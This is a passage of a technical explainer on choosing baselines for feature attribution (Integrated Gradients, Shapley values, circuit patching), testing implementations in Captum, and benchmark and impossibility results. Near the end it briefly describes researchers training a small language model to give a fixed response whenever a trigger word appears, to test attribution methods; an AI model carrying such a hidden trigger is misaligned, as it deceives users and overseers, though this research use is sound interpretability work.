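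These methods also give zero to any component whose activation is the same on the two prompts. In models such as GPT-2 and Llama, the activations at each word depend only on that word and the ones before it. Everything the model computes at "The", before "keys" or "key", is therefore the same in both runs and scores zero. A component that detects that a verb should come next may also score close to zero, although the model needs it for both prompts. Mueller and colleagues note that the choice of second prompt largely defines the task being explained.

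A component can also score zero because its positive and negative scores cancel. This can happen in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), which adds up a component's scores over all word positions. *Beyond Patching* (2026) prevents cancellation by adding the absolute values of the scores of a unit's connections.

The choice of output measure can also make every score zero. Some researchers use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much the model's output probabilities differ from those on the first prompt. When nothing has been replaced, the divergence is at its minimum of zero, so its gradient is also zero. Plain attribution patching then gives only zero scores, however much the prompts differ. EAP-IG avoids this because it also uses gradients at points between the prompts.

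One recent correction can produce the opposite error, a nonzero score for an unchanged component. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, measure some components exactly and add the median error to the estimates for all the others. This reduced the average error by up to 26 percent for the same amount of computation. But if a component's activation doesn't change, its estimate of zero is already correct, and adding the median moves it away from zero.

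When the two prompts are identical, all the measured errors are zero, so this version still meets the whole-vector requirement. Another version corrects a component's average score over many prompts by adding its average error on earlier prompts, so it would give nonzero averages even for pairs of identical prompts. Skipping the correction wherever the activation has not changed would fix both problems.

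## Choosing the baseline

Methods that meet the feature-wise zero requirement give no credit to a feature that has the same value in the explicand and the baseline. This is correct when the user wants to compare two inputs, but it can mislead when the baseline stands for missing information. Every common baseline has this defect or another, so the choice has to depend on what the user wants to know.

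### Black pixels and missing values

With a black baseline, Integrated Gradients gives black pixels zero attribution, even when they are part of the object being classified. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee, *Distill*, 2020) shows this with a photograph of a killer whale. An image classifier recognised the animal, but Integrated Gradients did not highlight the black parts of its body. The black pixels of a blackbird also score zero. Changing the baseline to another single colour only moves the problem to pixels of that colour. The survey *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) still lists this problem among the weaknesses of Integrated Gradients.

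A model with two pixels can reproduce it. Let each pixel range from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and let F = (1 − x1)x2. The output is highest when the first pixel is black and the second is white, so F is a crude detector of a black bird against a bright sky. For the explicand (0, 1), the output is 1. Integrated Gradients and Baseline Shapley both give the following scores for this model.

| Baseline | Output at baseline | Bird pixel | Sky pixel |
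|---|---|---|---|
| Black (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| White (1, 1) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Grey (0.5, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| Most distant (1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

All four rows are correct. Starting from a black image, only the sky has to change to produce the explicand, so the sky gets all the credit. Although the bird gets no credit in the first row, the model still depends on it, since turning the bird pixel white would lower the output from 1 to 0.

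Ancona and colleagues trace the problem to an ambiguity in the baseline. It has to be a possible input to the model, so the value that marks a feature as missing is also a value the feature can really have. For example, Sturmfels and colleagues describe a medical model that has learned that very low blood sugar is dangerous. If zero marks blood sugar as missing, a patient whose blood sugar really is zero gets an attribution score of zero for it, even though that level would be fatal.

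One solution is a placeholder distinct from every real value, such as a separate code for "not measured". This works only if the training data included the code, because otherwise the model's output for it is arbitrary. Most image and tabular models have no such code, so their users have to choose among ordinary values.

### Zero, the mean and the median

Zero is the traditional choice. Ancona and colleagues explain that if a network has no biases and its activation functions return zero at zero, an all-zero input produces an output of zero for every class, so the scores add up to the whole output. They found that the output is often close to zero even in networks with biases, and they call the choice reasonable but arbitrary. However, a zero input does not always produce a zero output. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A New Baseline Assumption of Integated Gradients Based on Shaply value*,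 point out that even a model as simple as F = x + 1 returns 1 at zero.

The meaning of a zero baseline also depends on how the developers prepared the data. Ancona and colleagues scaled their images of handwritten digits so that the background was −1 and the pen strokes were 1. Their zero baseline was therefore a uniform mid-grey, and background pixels could receive attribution. In tables, developers often subtract each column's mean, which makes the zero baseline the average record. If a column instead codes four categories as 0, 1, 2 and 3, zero is the first category. Haug, Zürn and colleagues warn in *On Baselines for Local Feature Attributions* (2021) that a zero baseline makes the attributions meaningless in that case. Converting the baseline back into the original units helps developers judge whether it makes sense.

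A comparison with the average is easy to understand, but the mean of the training data may not resemble any real input. Sarpong and Commey note that the average of the photographs in ImageNet, a large image collection, is uniform grey. The average borrower might have 0.4 missed payments and own 0.6 of a home. If the data form two separate clusters, the mean can fall in the empty space between them, where the model has had no training.

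The median, the middle value of each feature, is less sensitive to outliers than the mean. A few very rich applicants can raise the mean income a lot but hardly affect the median. The median of a count is also usually a whole number. But taking the median of each feature separately can produce an impossible record. Suppose 40 percent of borrowers own their home, 35 percent rent and 25 percent live with family, and the table has a yes-or-no column for each. The median of every column is "no", so the baseline borrower belongs to none of the three groups, although every real borrower belongs to one.

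The median also gives many people a score of zero. If 70 percent of borrowers have never missed a payment, the median is zero missed payments, so all of them score zero for their clean records, however much the model rewards them. If the baseline is instead the mean, say 0.4 missed payments, and a linear model adds 0.5 to the log odds of default for each missed payment, a clean record scores −0.2, which counts in the borrower's favour. The median is therefore better for showing what is unusual about a borrower, and the mean is better for showing strengths that many borrowers share.

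### Blurred images, noise and the most distant input

For images, Sturmfels and colleagues compare several baselines that are not a single colour. The blurred baseline replaces each pixel with a weighted average of the pixels around it, which matches most people's idea of an image with its information removed. But a pixel that resembles its neighbours hardly changes, so it receives little attribution, and the method favours edges and fine texture. The middle of a large black area, such as the body of a killer whale, stays black unless the blur is wider than the area, so the method may highlight only the whale's outline.

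Another option is to use a noise image as the baseline, drawing each pixel at random from the permitted range. Few pixels match the explicand exactly, but some come close by chance and score near zero, which leaves random speckles in the attribution map. Averaging the scores over many draws removes the speckles. A variant adds normally distributed noise to the explicand itself. If the noise is weak, the object is still recognisable in the baseline, so the scores don't show the effect of removing the object.

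The most distant baseline sets each pixel to black or white, whichever is further from the pixel's value in the explicand. Every pixel therefore changes by at least half its range, so none has the same value in the baseline and the explicand. Sturmfels and colleagues object that this baseline contains a lot of information about the explicand. For example, a black bird against a white sky becomes a white bird against a black sky, with the same outline. The scores then explain the difference between a picture and its negative, which few users want to know.

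Blurred, randomly sampled and maximum-distance baselines are harder to justify for tables than for images. Columns have no natural neighbours, so the result of blurring a row depends on the order of its columns. Sampling each column separately can produce an impossible record, such as a 19-year-old with 30 years of credit history. The record farthest from the input consists entirely of extreme values.

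### Samples from the training data

A user can also draw baselines from the training data and average the scores, as expected gradients does. Every baseline is then a real input. Black pixels can receive credit because most training images have other colours in the same positions. Sturmfels and colleagues found that the scores needed more gradient calculations to converge to the correct total than with a single baseline.

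Using real data as baselines does not make every input along the path realistic. The midpoint between two photographs is a double exposure, which the model has probably never seen. The result also depends on which data the user samples from, so the user has to choose a population instead of a single baseline.

Liu and colleagues propose a different set of baselines in a method called Shapley Integrated Gradients. It starts from a default image, restores randomly chosen patches of the explicand, and uses each partly restored image as a baseline for Integrated Gradients. It then averages the scores. *FRInGe* (2026) groups this method with other attempts to make the choice of baseline less arbitrary by averaging over baselines or building sets of them. Shapley Integrated Gradients still needs a default image, though. If that image is black, a black pixel in the explicand is black in every baseline,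 so it still scores zero.

### Neutral outputs and the decision boundary

Some researchers define the baseline by the model's output. For a classifier with two classes, a neutral input is one for which the model gives each class a probability of 0.5. Such inputs form the decision boundary. The difference F(x) − F(x') then measures how far the model's prediction for the explicand is from 0.5.

A model usually has many neutral inputs. Liu and colleagues give the example F = x³ − 6x² + 11x − 6, which is zero at 1, 2 and 3. With only one feature, the choice among these does not affect a complete method, because the score is F(x) in each case. With two features, the choice can change the scores. For example, if F = x1 − x2 is the log odds of one class, the decision boundary is where F = 0, so (0, 0) and (2, 2) are both neutral baselines. For the explicand (3, 1), the first gives scores of 3 and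 −1, while the second gives 1 and 1, so the choice of baseline determines whether the second feature appears to have lowered or raised the output.

Morasso, Dolci and colleagues (2025), in *Guidelines for the Choice of the Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods*, add two conditions to settle the matter. The baseline should resemble the training data, and it should be the boundary point closest to the explicand. They search for boundary points as follows:

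1. Start from a training example and compute the model's probabilities for the two classes.
2. Pick a random training example from the class that the model currently finds less likely.
3. Move part of the way towards it. The step is longer when the probability is further from 0.5, and the user can make later steps shorter.
4. Repeat from the new point until the probability is close enough to 0.5.

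Many such searches produce a set of boundary points, and the user picks the one nearest to the explicand. Morasso and colleagues argue that the search must end at the boundary because the step length is zero only there. This does not follow if the steps also shrink over time, because they can become too short for the search to reach the boundary.

They tested the method with Integrated Gradients on four artificial datasets. The smallest had two features, and the largest consisted of 2,500 simulated brain images with 5,290 pixels, of which 53 carried information about the class. On the two-feature datasets, the search found the same boundary as SplineCAM, an exact method for small problems. In the examples they show, the nearest boundary point gave only positive scores, while more distant baselines gave both positive and negative ones. They explain the mixed signs by noting that lines from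 those baselines to the explicand cross the boundary several times, and conclude that the nearest point gives the most accurate attributions.

The positive signs are weak evidence of accuracy, because for a linear model they follow from geometry alone. The line from the nearest boundary point to the explicand runs in the direction of the model's coefficients. If these are w1, …, wn, feature i therefore receives the share

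wi² / (w1² + … + wn²)

of the total, which cannot be negative. The shares are also the same for every explicand, so two applicants rejected for quite different reasons would get the same ranking of features. The nearest point also depends on the units. In the example above, measuring the second feature in units half as large changes the scores from 1 and 1 to 1.6 and 0.4.

One clear advantage of the method is that, in a linear model, it gives some credit to every feature the model uses, as long as the explicand is not on the boundary. This is because the nearest boundary point leaves a feature unchanged only if its coefficient is zero. This solves the problem of the black pixels. But positive scores do not show whether a high or a low value of a feature favours the predicted class, which matters to doctors looking for signs of disease. Morasso and colleagues therefore recommend examining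 the average gradient and the feature's change from the baseline separately.

### An input from another class

A baseline can also come from a class that the user wants to contrast with the prediction. To explain why a model reads a digit as an 8 and not a 3, one can use a picture of a 3 as the baseline. The strokes that close the two loops then receive the attribution, and the pixels that both digits share score zero, which is appropriate because they do not distinguish the digits. The difference between the two class scores is a sensible choice for F, since a change in the score for 8 alone does not show how the score for 3 changed.

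This works best when each feature means the same thing in both examples. In two photographs of different animals, the same position may show an ear in one and grass in the other, so the scores mix differences between the animals with differences in pose and background. The scores also depend on which example is chosen, as they did with the two groups of narrowly approved applicants in the simulated credit data.

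### Text

A language model represents each token (a word or part of a word) by an embedding, so Integrated Gradients needs a baseline embedding for every position in the text. *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers* (2025) considers four baselines for RoBERTa, a model trained to fill in hidden words: all zeros, the token that marks a hidden word, the token that pads short texts to a fixed length, and the average of all embeddings. It recommends a baseline for which the model's output is close to zero, so that the word scores add up to the model's output for the text.

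The mask token, which stands for a hidden word, comes closest to a true "missing" value because ordinary text never contains it and the model has learned what it means. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) uses it for this reason in a model trained to predict hidden words at every position. Training includes hidden words and real words, but not the blends of their embeddings that lie on the straight line between them. The paper therefore goes too far in arguing that the path from baseline to explicand consists of states that occurred in training.

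Most chatbots use autoregressive models, which predict each token from the ones before it and have no learned token for missing information. *Jacobian Scopes* (2026) tests a zero baseline in such a model. Integrated Gradients gave too much credit to tokens early in the text and obscured the decisive token, "Columbia". Embeddings close to zero are unlike anything in the training data, and the gradients there were large enough to dominate the result. *Jacobian Scopes* concludes that Integrated Gradients performs poorly for large language models. The example supports that conclusion only for a zero baseline, since a more realistic baseline might not produce such large gradients.

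*AxBench* (2025), a benchmark for steering language models and detecting concepts in them, uses the embedding of a single space as its baseline. A space is at least a real token, but it also has a function in text, and at the embedding layer a real space in the input would score zero. *AxBench* applies this baseline to the model's intermediate activations, where the comparison is less clear because the activation at a space also carries information from the words before it, which the embedding lacks.

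The baseline can also be a second prompt, as in the studies of circuits. This compares two ordinary sentences, so no placeholder is needed for a missing word. However, the user has to write a suitable second sentence for every explicand, and words that both sentences share at the same positions score zero.

### Time series and climate

If the baseline for a time series is constant, the scores include the effect of the season. Suppose a model predicts electricity demand from temperature, and the explicand is a July day at 25°C. If the baseline is the annual average of 10°C, most of the score reflects the fact that it is summer, whereas with the July average of 22°C it reflects only the three extra degrees. Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, suggest an average for each day of the year as one option for weather models. Other options are a reference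 forecast or another forecast from the same ensemble, which is a set of forecasts that start from slightly different conditions.

A 2023 study by Mamalakis and colleagues used three baselines to explain the same prediction, a neural network's estimate of the global average temperature from a map of yearly temperatures.

| Baseline | What the scores explain | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0°C everywhere | Why the network predicted 15.4°C and not 0°C | High scores across the tropics and subtropics |
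| Average of 1850–1880 | Why 2022 was warmer than the pre-industrial period | High scores over land and mid-latitude oceans |
| The year 2025 | Why 2022 was 0.3°C cooler than 2025 | Low scores everywhere |

In the same study, Integrated Gradients and a Shapley-based method gave almost identical results whenever they used the same baseline. For this network, the choice of baseline mattered more than the choice between these two methods.

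Higgs and colleagues ran their own experiment on the Lorenz-63 system, a set of three chaotic equations often used as a simple model of the weather. They trained a network to predict the system's three variables a short time ahead, which it did almost perfectly (R² = 0.9999). Because the equations are known, they could calculate the scores a method would give if the network had learned the true system. They did this for methods with an implied baseline of zero, such as gradient times input, and for methods that used the system's average state as an explicit baseline.

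At 500 sampled states, the sizes of the scores correlated at 0.86 to 0.99 with the true scores of the same type, excluding one variant of layer-wise relevance propagation. They correlated at only 0.19 to 0.33 with the true scores of the other type. Knowing the equations was therefore not enough to identify a single correct attribution.

The experiment does not isolate the effect of the baseline, because the two methods also differ in where they measure the gradient. Gradient times input uses the gradient at the explicand, while Integrated Gradients averages it along a line. Higgs and colleagues did not try several baselines with one method, but they do point out defects in both baselines they used. The system never visits the all-zero state and may never visit an average state.

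### Holding fixed what an applicant cannot change

Zero scores can also be useful. Sundararajan and Najmi suggest setting the baseline's age to a rejected loan applicant's own age, so that age gets a score of zero and only features the applicant can change receive credit.

Suppose a lender calculates a credit score as

F = 300 + 2 · age + 0.1 · age · income

with income in thousands of dollars. An applicant aged 25 who earns $30,000 gets 425 points. A typical approved borrower, aged 45 and earning $50,000, gets 615. A 25-year-old who earns $50,000 gets 475. Integrated Gradients and Baseline Shapley agree on this model.

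| Baseline | Points to explain | Age | Income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 45, earning $50,000 | −190 | −120 | −70 |
| Aged 25, earning $50,000 | −50 | 0 | −50 |

Deleting age from the first row would wrongly suggest that an income of $50,000 adds 70 points for this applicant. It adds only 50, because in this model extra income counts for less at a younger age. Changing the baseline gives the correct figure.

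The zero for age in the second row follows from the choice of baseline and does not show that the model ignores age, which accounts for most of the gap to the typical borrower. An auditor who wants to know whether a lender penalises young people should therefore not fix age in this way. The lender could use such a baseline to hide the penalty.

The baseline's other values also have to be consistent with the fixed ones. For example, a 25-year-old could not have the typical borrower's 20 years of credit history. A real approved borrower of the applicant's age is a safer choice.

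### How baselines performed in comparisons

Two early studies compared baselines by removing the features with the highest scores and measuring how much the model's output or accuracy fell. A larger fall suggests that the model relies more on the features that were removed.

Sturmfels and colleagues compared baselines on 1,000 photographs that the classifier had labelled correctly, using 500 samples for each attribution. They replaced the highest-scoring pixels with average values or with blurred ones. Baselines drawn from the training data or from uniform noise did better than most others. The blurred baseline did equally well, but only when the test also replaced pixels with blurred ones, so the result partly depends on how the test fills in what it removes. When they removed a box around the centre of the highlighted area, all baselines performed about the same, and only slightly better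 than random scores. They did not name a best baseline.

Haug and colleagues tested six baselines on tabular data, using four attribution methods and five datasets. The datasets ranged from 11 features for predicting repeat offences to 561 for recognising physical activities from sensor readings. They replaced the highest-scoring features with random noise and measured the fall in the F1 score, a measure of accuracy that allows for classes of unequal size. Four baselines generally did well: a constant, a blurred record, the explicand with normally distributed noise added, and the average over a sample of training records. Uniform noise and the most distant record often did little better than random.

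Uniform noise therefore did well on photographs and badly on tables. Haug and colleagues suggest that uniform draws fall too far from real tabular data, which is often unevenly distributed. Their constant baseline did well, but they had rescaled the numerical columns to have a mean of zero. If the constant was zero, their usual example, it equaled the mean of each of those columns, so the result would not support using zero for data in its original units.

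### One neutral baseline or many questions

Morasso and colleagues argue that each explicand has a best baseline and that researchers should look for it. Their strongest argument is that if any baseline is acceptable, an analyst can try several and report the one that gives a convenient explanation. Two hospitals could also use the same model on the same scan and, with different baselines, highlight different parts of the brain. A fixed rule for choosing the baseline prevents both problems, and a baseline on the decision boundary relates directly to the decision the user wants explained.

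Sundararajan and Najmi instead treat the baseline as a way to state the context of an explanation, and Higgs and colleagues hold that the reference determines which question an attribution answers. Sarpong and Commey give a minimal example, F = x1x2 with explicand (1, 1). The baseline (0, 0) gives each feature 1/2, while (1, 0) gives 0 to the first and 1 to the second. Both attributions divide the same rise in output from 0 to 1, but relative to different inputs, so each is valid for its own baseline. Likewise, comparing 2022 with the pre-industrial period answers a different question from comparing it with 2025.

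This second view is more convincing. Neutrality alone does not pick out one baseline, and adding the condition of nearness requires choosing a way to measure distance. Many models also have no decision boundary. For example, a network that predicts temperature has no output that counts as undecided. A lender explaining a rejection may need to compare the applicant with people who were approved rather than with a borderline case.

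Users can guard against convenient explanations without a universal baseline by choosing the comparison before they see any scores. Higgs and colleagues recommend deriving it from the question being studied and reporting it with every attribution. For example, a hospital could decide in advance to compare each scan with those of healthy people of the same age. Another hospital could then repeat the analysis or object to the comparison.

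## Checking an implementation and comparing results

Three short tests catch many faults in the code of a baseline attribution method. The first runs the method with the explicand equal to the baseline, the second runs it with one feature at its baseline value, and the third compares the sum of the scores with F(x) − F(x'). Passing them shows that the code behaves correctly on the inputs tried, but not that the scores predict how the model's output changes when a feature changes.

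### Three tests in order

One test of an implementation is to set the explicand equal to the baseline, which should make every score zero. The baseline for this test should not be all zeros, because gradient times input would then pass too. For F = (x1 + x2)³, the point (5, 1) is a suitable baseline. Nonzero scores suggest that the code ignores the baseline, leaves out the factor xi − xi', adds noise to the explicand, or follows a path that leaves the baseline and returns. A result of NaN ("not a number") probably comes from multiplying an infinite gradient by zero, as happens with √x at zero.

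The second test keeps one feature at its baseline value and changes the others. With explicand (5, 1) and baseline (5, 0), the scores should be 0 and 91. The model needs an interaction between features because some faulty rules give correct zeros on additive models. A failure is not always a bug, since conductance and Blur Integrated Gradients break the feature-wise requirement by design. It can also mean the code uses a different baseline from the one the user intended. For example, if the developers subtracted the average colour from every image, a baseline of zeros represents that colour rather than black, so black pixels get nonzero scores.

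The third test looks for a gap between the sum of the scores and F(x) − F(x'). Such a gap can come from:

- too few steps in a numerical integral;
- two different outputs, such as scores for the log odds compared with a difference in probability;
- a network left in training mode, where some layers switch off neurons at random and the same input gives different outputs;
- a method that does not satisfy completeness.

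Increasing the number of steps separates the first cause from the rest, because it shrinks only integration error. The sum can still be correct when it is divided wrongly among the features. If code swaps two columns with scores of 36 and 180, the total is still 216, so the code passes this test but fails the second.

For methods that satisfy completeness as an axiom, the completeness check measures how well a program approximates the exact formula. Sarpong and Commey call the check trivial for these methods, which is true of the exact formula but not of a program that approximates it.

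### What the first test misses

For Integrated Gradients, the first test cannot detect integration error, because the factor xi − xi' makes the scores exactly zero however coarse the approximation of the integral is. For the same reason, the second test cannot detect integration error in the score of the feature that has not changed.

Chen gives a common approximation, which divides the line into n equal steps and averages the gradient at the far end of each, with n between 20 and 300. For the cube, with explicand (5, 1) and baseline (0, 0), the scores then add up to

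108(n + 1)(2n + 1)/n²

The correct total is 216.

| Where the code takes the gradient | Steps | Sum of scores | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of each step | 1 | 648.0 | +432.0 |
| End of each step | 20 | 232.5 | +16.5 |
| End of each step | 300 | 217.1 | +1.1 |
| Middle of each step | 20 | 215.9 | −0.1 |

The gradient rises along this line, so its value at the end of a step is always higher than its average over the step. With one step, the method is gradient times input. When the number of steps is already large, doubling it roughly halves the error, but evaluating the gradient at the middle of each step instead of the end reduces the error far more, with no extra gradient evaluations.

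Captum's *Integrated Gradients* documentation lists 50 steps and the Gauss–Legendre rule as the defaults. This rule uses unequally spaced points and weights that make the integral exact for polynomials up to a certain degree. Two points are enough for the cube, so the cube is a poor test of Captum's accuracy. A function with a kink, such as F = ReLU(x − 0.51), is a harder test. With baseline 0 and explicand 1, its gradient is 0 below 0.51 and 1 above it, so the true score is 0.49. Half of the 50 points lie above 0.5, the nearest at about 0.516, so the estimate is 0.50, about 2 percent too high.

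Captum returns the gap between the sum of the scores and the difference in output only if the user requests it. In Captum's introductory example with a small network, the gaps are about 0.0000002 and −0.0000005, which is ordinary rounding error.

### Settings that break the zeros

Captum's multiply_by_inputs option controls whether attributions include the factor xi − xi'. It is on by default. When it is off, Captum returns the average gradient along the line. For the cube, with explicand and baseline both at (5, 1), each feature then scores 108, which violates the zero-at-baseline requirement. The documentation calls this "local attribution", so the omission is deliberate. A test from (0, 0) to (1, 1) would not expose the change, because the missing factor is 1 for both features.

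Noise is a less obvious cause. Some users average Integrated Gradients over noisy copies of the explicand to get a smoother map. For F = x², the score without noise is x² − x'². Adding noise ε to the explicand changes it to (x + ε)² − x'², which averages

x² − x'² + σ²

where σ² is the variance of the noise. At x = x', the score is therefore σ² on average instead of zero.

Captum's NoiseTunnel averages scores over noisy copies of the input and, by default, adds no noise to the baseline. It defaults to five copies and a standard deviation of 1, so F = x² scores about 1 at the baseline instead of 0, with large random variation between runs. The reported gap does not show this problem because Captum compares each noisy copy's scores with that copy's output. To detect it, the user has to compare the averaged scores with the output for the original explicand.

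This fault wouldn't show up in the average scores for a linear model, because positive and negative noise cancel. But the tool can also average squared scores, which gives even F = 3x a score of 9σ² at the baseline. Adding the same noise to the explicand and the baseline would restore the zeros, because each noisy explicand would then equal its noisy baseline.

Gradient SHAP, a sampling method in the same library, also adds noise. An example in *Model Interpretability for PyTorch*, Captum's download page on PyPI, uses noise with a standard deviation of 0.09. For F = x² and a single baseline, the attribution at the baseline is then 0.0081 on average instead of zero, an error small enough to overlook easily.

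Heat maps can make correct scores look wrong. Captum's drawing tool divides all scores by a value close to the largest one, so that the pixels with the highest scores appear in full colour. If that value is zero, the map is blank. If it is nonzero but below 0.00001, the tool issues a warning and still rescales the scores. Suppose a user saves the baseline image and reloads it as the explicand, and rounding changes some pixels by a ten-millionth. The scores are then close to zero, as they should be, but the map can look as vivid as one for an explicand that really differs from the baseline.

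Captum used to skip the rescaling when attribution values were smaller than 1e-5. In *Why not scale values when attribution values smaller than 1e-5?* (2020), the user andreimargeloiu objected that this left the maps almost white for some models trained to resist adversarial inputs. The gradients of these models are genuinely small, and the warning had not appeared on screen. A maintainer explained that the check was there to avoid magnifying rounding error, but agreed that rescaling with a warning was better. No fixed threshold suits both genuinely small gradients and rounding error, so it is safer to print the largest score next to the map and compare it with F(x) − F(x').

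### Models with known answers

A stricter test uses a model for which the correct scores are known. In *XAI-Units*, Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) built small networks by hand, each with one kind of behaviour, and paired them with artificial data. They ran common methods on 1,000 records per network and repeated this five times. The average squared errors for four of the networks were as follows.

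| Method | Weighted sum | Features that cancel | Features that interact | Meaningful zeros |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.000 | 0.175 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.000 | 0.175 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Gradient times input | 0.000 | 0.175 | 0.000 | 11.899 |
| Sampled Shapley values | 0.000 | 0.055 | 0.073 | 0.000 |

The last column is for a network in which a value of zero affects the output, as a heart rate of zero would in a medical model. Gradient times input gives a feature with a value of zero a score of zero, and so would Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline. The perfect result for Integrated Gradients therefore indicates that this test uses a different baseline for those features.

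The known answers depend on a baseline. Lee and colleagues derived them by replacing inputs with a reference value, usually zero. For F = 3x1 + 2x2 and explicand (1, 1), the correct scores are 3 and 2 with baseline (0, 0), but 0 and 2 with baseline (1, 0). A correct program would therefore fail the check if its baseline differed from the one used to derive the known answers.

When features interact, their attributions also depend on how the joint effect is divided. Suppose a switch doubles the weight of a feature from 1 to 2, and the baseline is zero for both. In the explicand, the feature is 10 and the switch is on, so the output is 20. Baseline Shapley attributes 15 to the feature and 5 to the switch. A benchmark with reference values of 20 and 0 would count this as an error, although both answers satisfy completeness. The 0.073 in the table may therefore reflect a different division rather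 than a mistake.

The benchmark found a fault in Captum's version of DeepLIFT. In one test network, some features add the same amount to every class score, so they cannot affect the probabilities and should get no credit. Captum's version had an average error of 62.9 on this test. Lee and colleagues traced the error to a normalisation step. The DeepLIFT paper recommends this step for explaining class scores before they are converted to probabilities, but Captum applied it to the probabilities. Explaining the class scores without the step reduced the error to 0.99, and adding the step reduced it to zero.

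Lee and colleagues also trained Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model, to give a fixed response whenever a prompt contained a trigger word. With a blank space as the baseline token, removing one token at a time put all the credit on the trigger word. Sampled Shapley values put 67 percent on it, and Integrated Gradients only 4 percent. The poor results of Integrated Gradients on language models are therefore not confined to zero baselines. Lee and colleagues suggest that they arise because the method follows a straight line from the baseline to the input, and the points between two tokens have no meaning.

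### Scores for comparing methods

For most real models, the correct attributions are unknown, so researchers often compare methods by deletion and insertion. Deletion replaces pixels with a filler, starting with the highest-scoring ones, and records how fast the model's output falls. Insertion starts from an image made entirely of filler and restores the highest-scoring pixels first. In both tests, the filler serves as a baseline.

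*Back to the Baseline* tests how the choice of filler affects the ranking of attribution methods. It compares more than 15 methods on over 2,000 photographs, using ResNet50 and 11 fillers that include black, average colours, noise and shuffled pixels. The ranking by deletion changed greatly with the filler, so a researcher could choose a filler that favours a particular method. The ranking by insertion was much steadier, but 80 percent of the insertion score came from images that were, to the network, far from its training data, while 80 percent of the deletion score came from images closer to that data. Insertion's stability is therefore weak evidence of its quality, because insertion may mostly measure how the network handles unusual images.

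Even a linear model shows the effect. Let F = 3x1 + x2, with explicand (1, 5) and output 8. Setting the second feature to zero lowers the output by 5, and setting the first to zero lowers it by 3. The second should therefore come first, as it does under gradient times input and Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline. If the filler instead adds random noise to a feature, the change in output depends only on the coefficient, and *Back to the Baseline* finds that the plain gradient and SmoothGrad give the best order. (Its noise is never negative, so with positive coefficients the output rises, and the order has to be reversed to make it fall fastest.)

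A good filler should remove information without producing an image unlike the training data, and none of the usual fillers did both. Software that paints in a plausible background is also unreliable, because if a model recognises huskies by the snow behind them, the software may replace that snow with more snow. *Back to the Baseline* proposes an image optimised so that the network's second-to-last layer is close to zero. This image was a better compromise, but it has to be computed separately for each model.

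### What passing does not prove

Even a correct attribution may not show what would happen if one feature changed slightly, which users often want to know. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) cite a study of cancer trials in which researchers took Shapley values near zero to mean that certain eligibility rules had no effect on patients' survival. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that such conclusions can be no better than guesses.

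Their theorem covers methods that are complete and linear, such as Integrated Gradients and SHAP. Their linearity axiom concerns only models that are sums of one-feature functions, and it requires each feature's score to depend on its own function alone. The theorem has two further assumptions:

- The baseline, or part of the baseline distribution, lies outside the range of values that the user is asking about.
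- The class of models is rich enough to combine any behaviour of interest inside that range with simple straight pieces outside it. ReLU networks of moderate size can do this.

The user tries to decide, using only the scores, between two hypotheses about the model near the explicand, such as "rising" and "falling". Sensitivity and specificity are the probabilities of deciding correctly under each hypothesis, for the least favourable model. The theorem states that their sum is at most 1, and tossing a coin also gives a sum of 1.

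The proof adjusts the model far from the explicand. Suppose there is one feature, with explicand 0 and baseline 2, and the user asks about values between −1 and 1. Completeness fixes the score at F(0) − F(2).

| Model between −1 and 1 | F(0) | F(2) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises, F = x | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Falls, F = −x | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Flat, F = 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Rises, F = x | 0 | 5 | −5 |

The first three models have the same score although they behave differently near the explicand. The last model behaves exactly like the first there but has a different score. A zero score therefore doesn't show that the output is insensitive to the feature, and a negative score doesn't show that raising the feature lowers the output.

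When the explicand equals the baseline, the first assumption fails, but the scores are just as uninformative because the zero-at-baseline requirement makes them zero for every model. With a baseline of 0.5, however, the rising model scores −0.5 and the falling model scores 0.5, so scores from a baseline within the range of interest can distinguish the two models.

The plain gradient, which is not complete, detects whether the output is sensitive to sufficiently small changes. Bilodeau and colleagues also tested the methods on five tabular and three image datasets, training ten networks on each. They checked whether each method could tell if raising a feature would raise the output, and if the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every test. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data,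 but no method did well on images.

The first of these two experiments is weaker evidence against Integrated Gradients than it looks. It uses a score above a threshold to predict that raising the feature will raise the output, regardless of whether the feature is above or below its baseline. For F = 3x, with baseline 0 and explicand −1, the score is −3 even though raising x raises the output. Dividing the score by x − x', the feature's difference from its baseline, gives the correct slope of 3. One of the two baselines tested was the average record, which many values fall below. The other set every feature to its minimum, which avoids this problem, and it generally did better. The theorem still applies after the division, because dividing adds no information about the model.

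One reply is to restrict the class of models, since the theorem covers the worst case in a rich class and trained networks may be better behaved. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion for SHAP. The scores of d features, together with the output, give d equations about 2^d − 1 unknown averages of the model. In a very rich class, these equations may rule out almost nothing about the model's behaviour elsewhere, but in a simpler class they can be informative.

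Another reply is that an attribution relative to a baseline answers a different question. In the last row of the table, −5 correctly states how the output at 0 differs from the output at 2. The mistake is to read it as a slope. For questions about nearby changes, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend running the model on many nearby inputs. If the output can change by at most L per unit of the feature, then n random trials detect a change of at least ε within a distance δ with probability of at least

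1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

and never raise a false alarm. With L = 1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, five trials give 92 percent. The cost grows quickly when features change together, and ten features need about 20,000 trials for 90 percent.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that when features are strongly correlated, no ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete at once. Two equally accurate models may rely on different features from a correlated pair, so a faithful ranking can change when a developer retrains the model. A changed ranking therefore does not necessarily mean that the attribution code has a bug.

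### Comparing two methods and reporting the result

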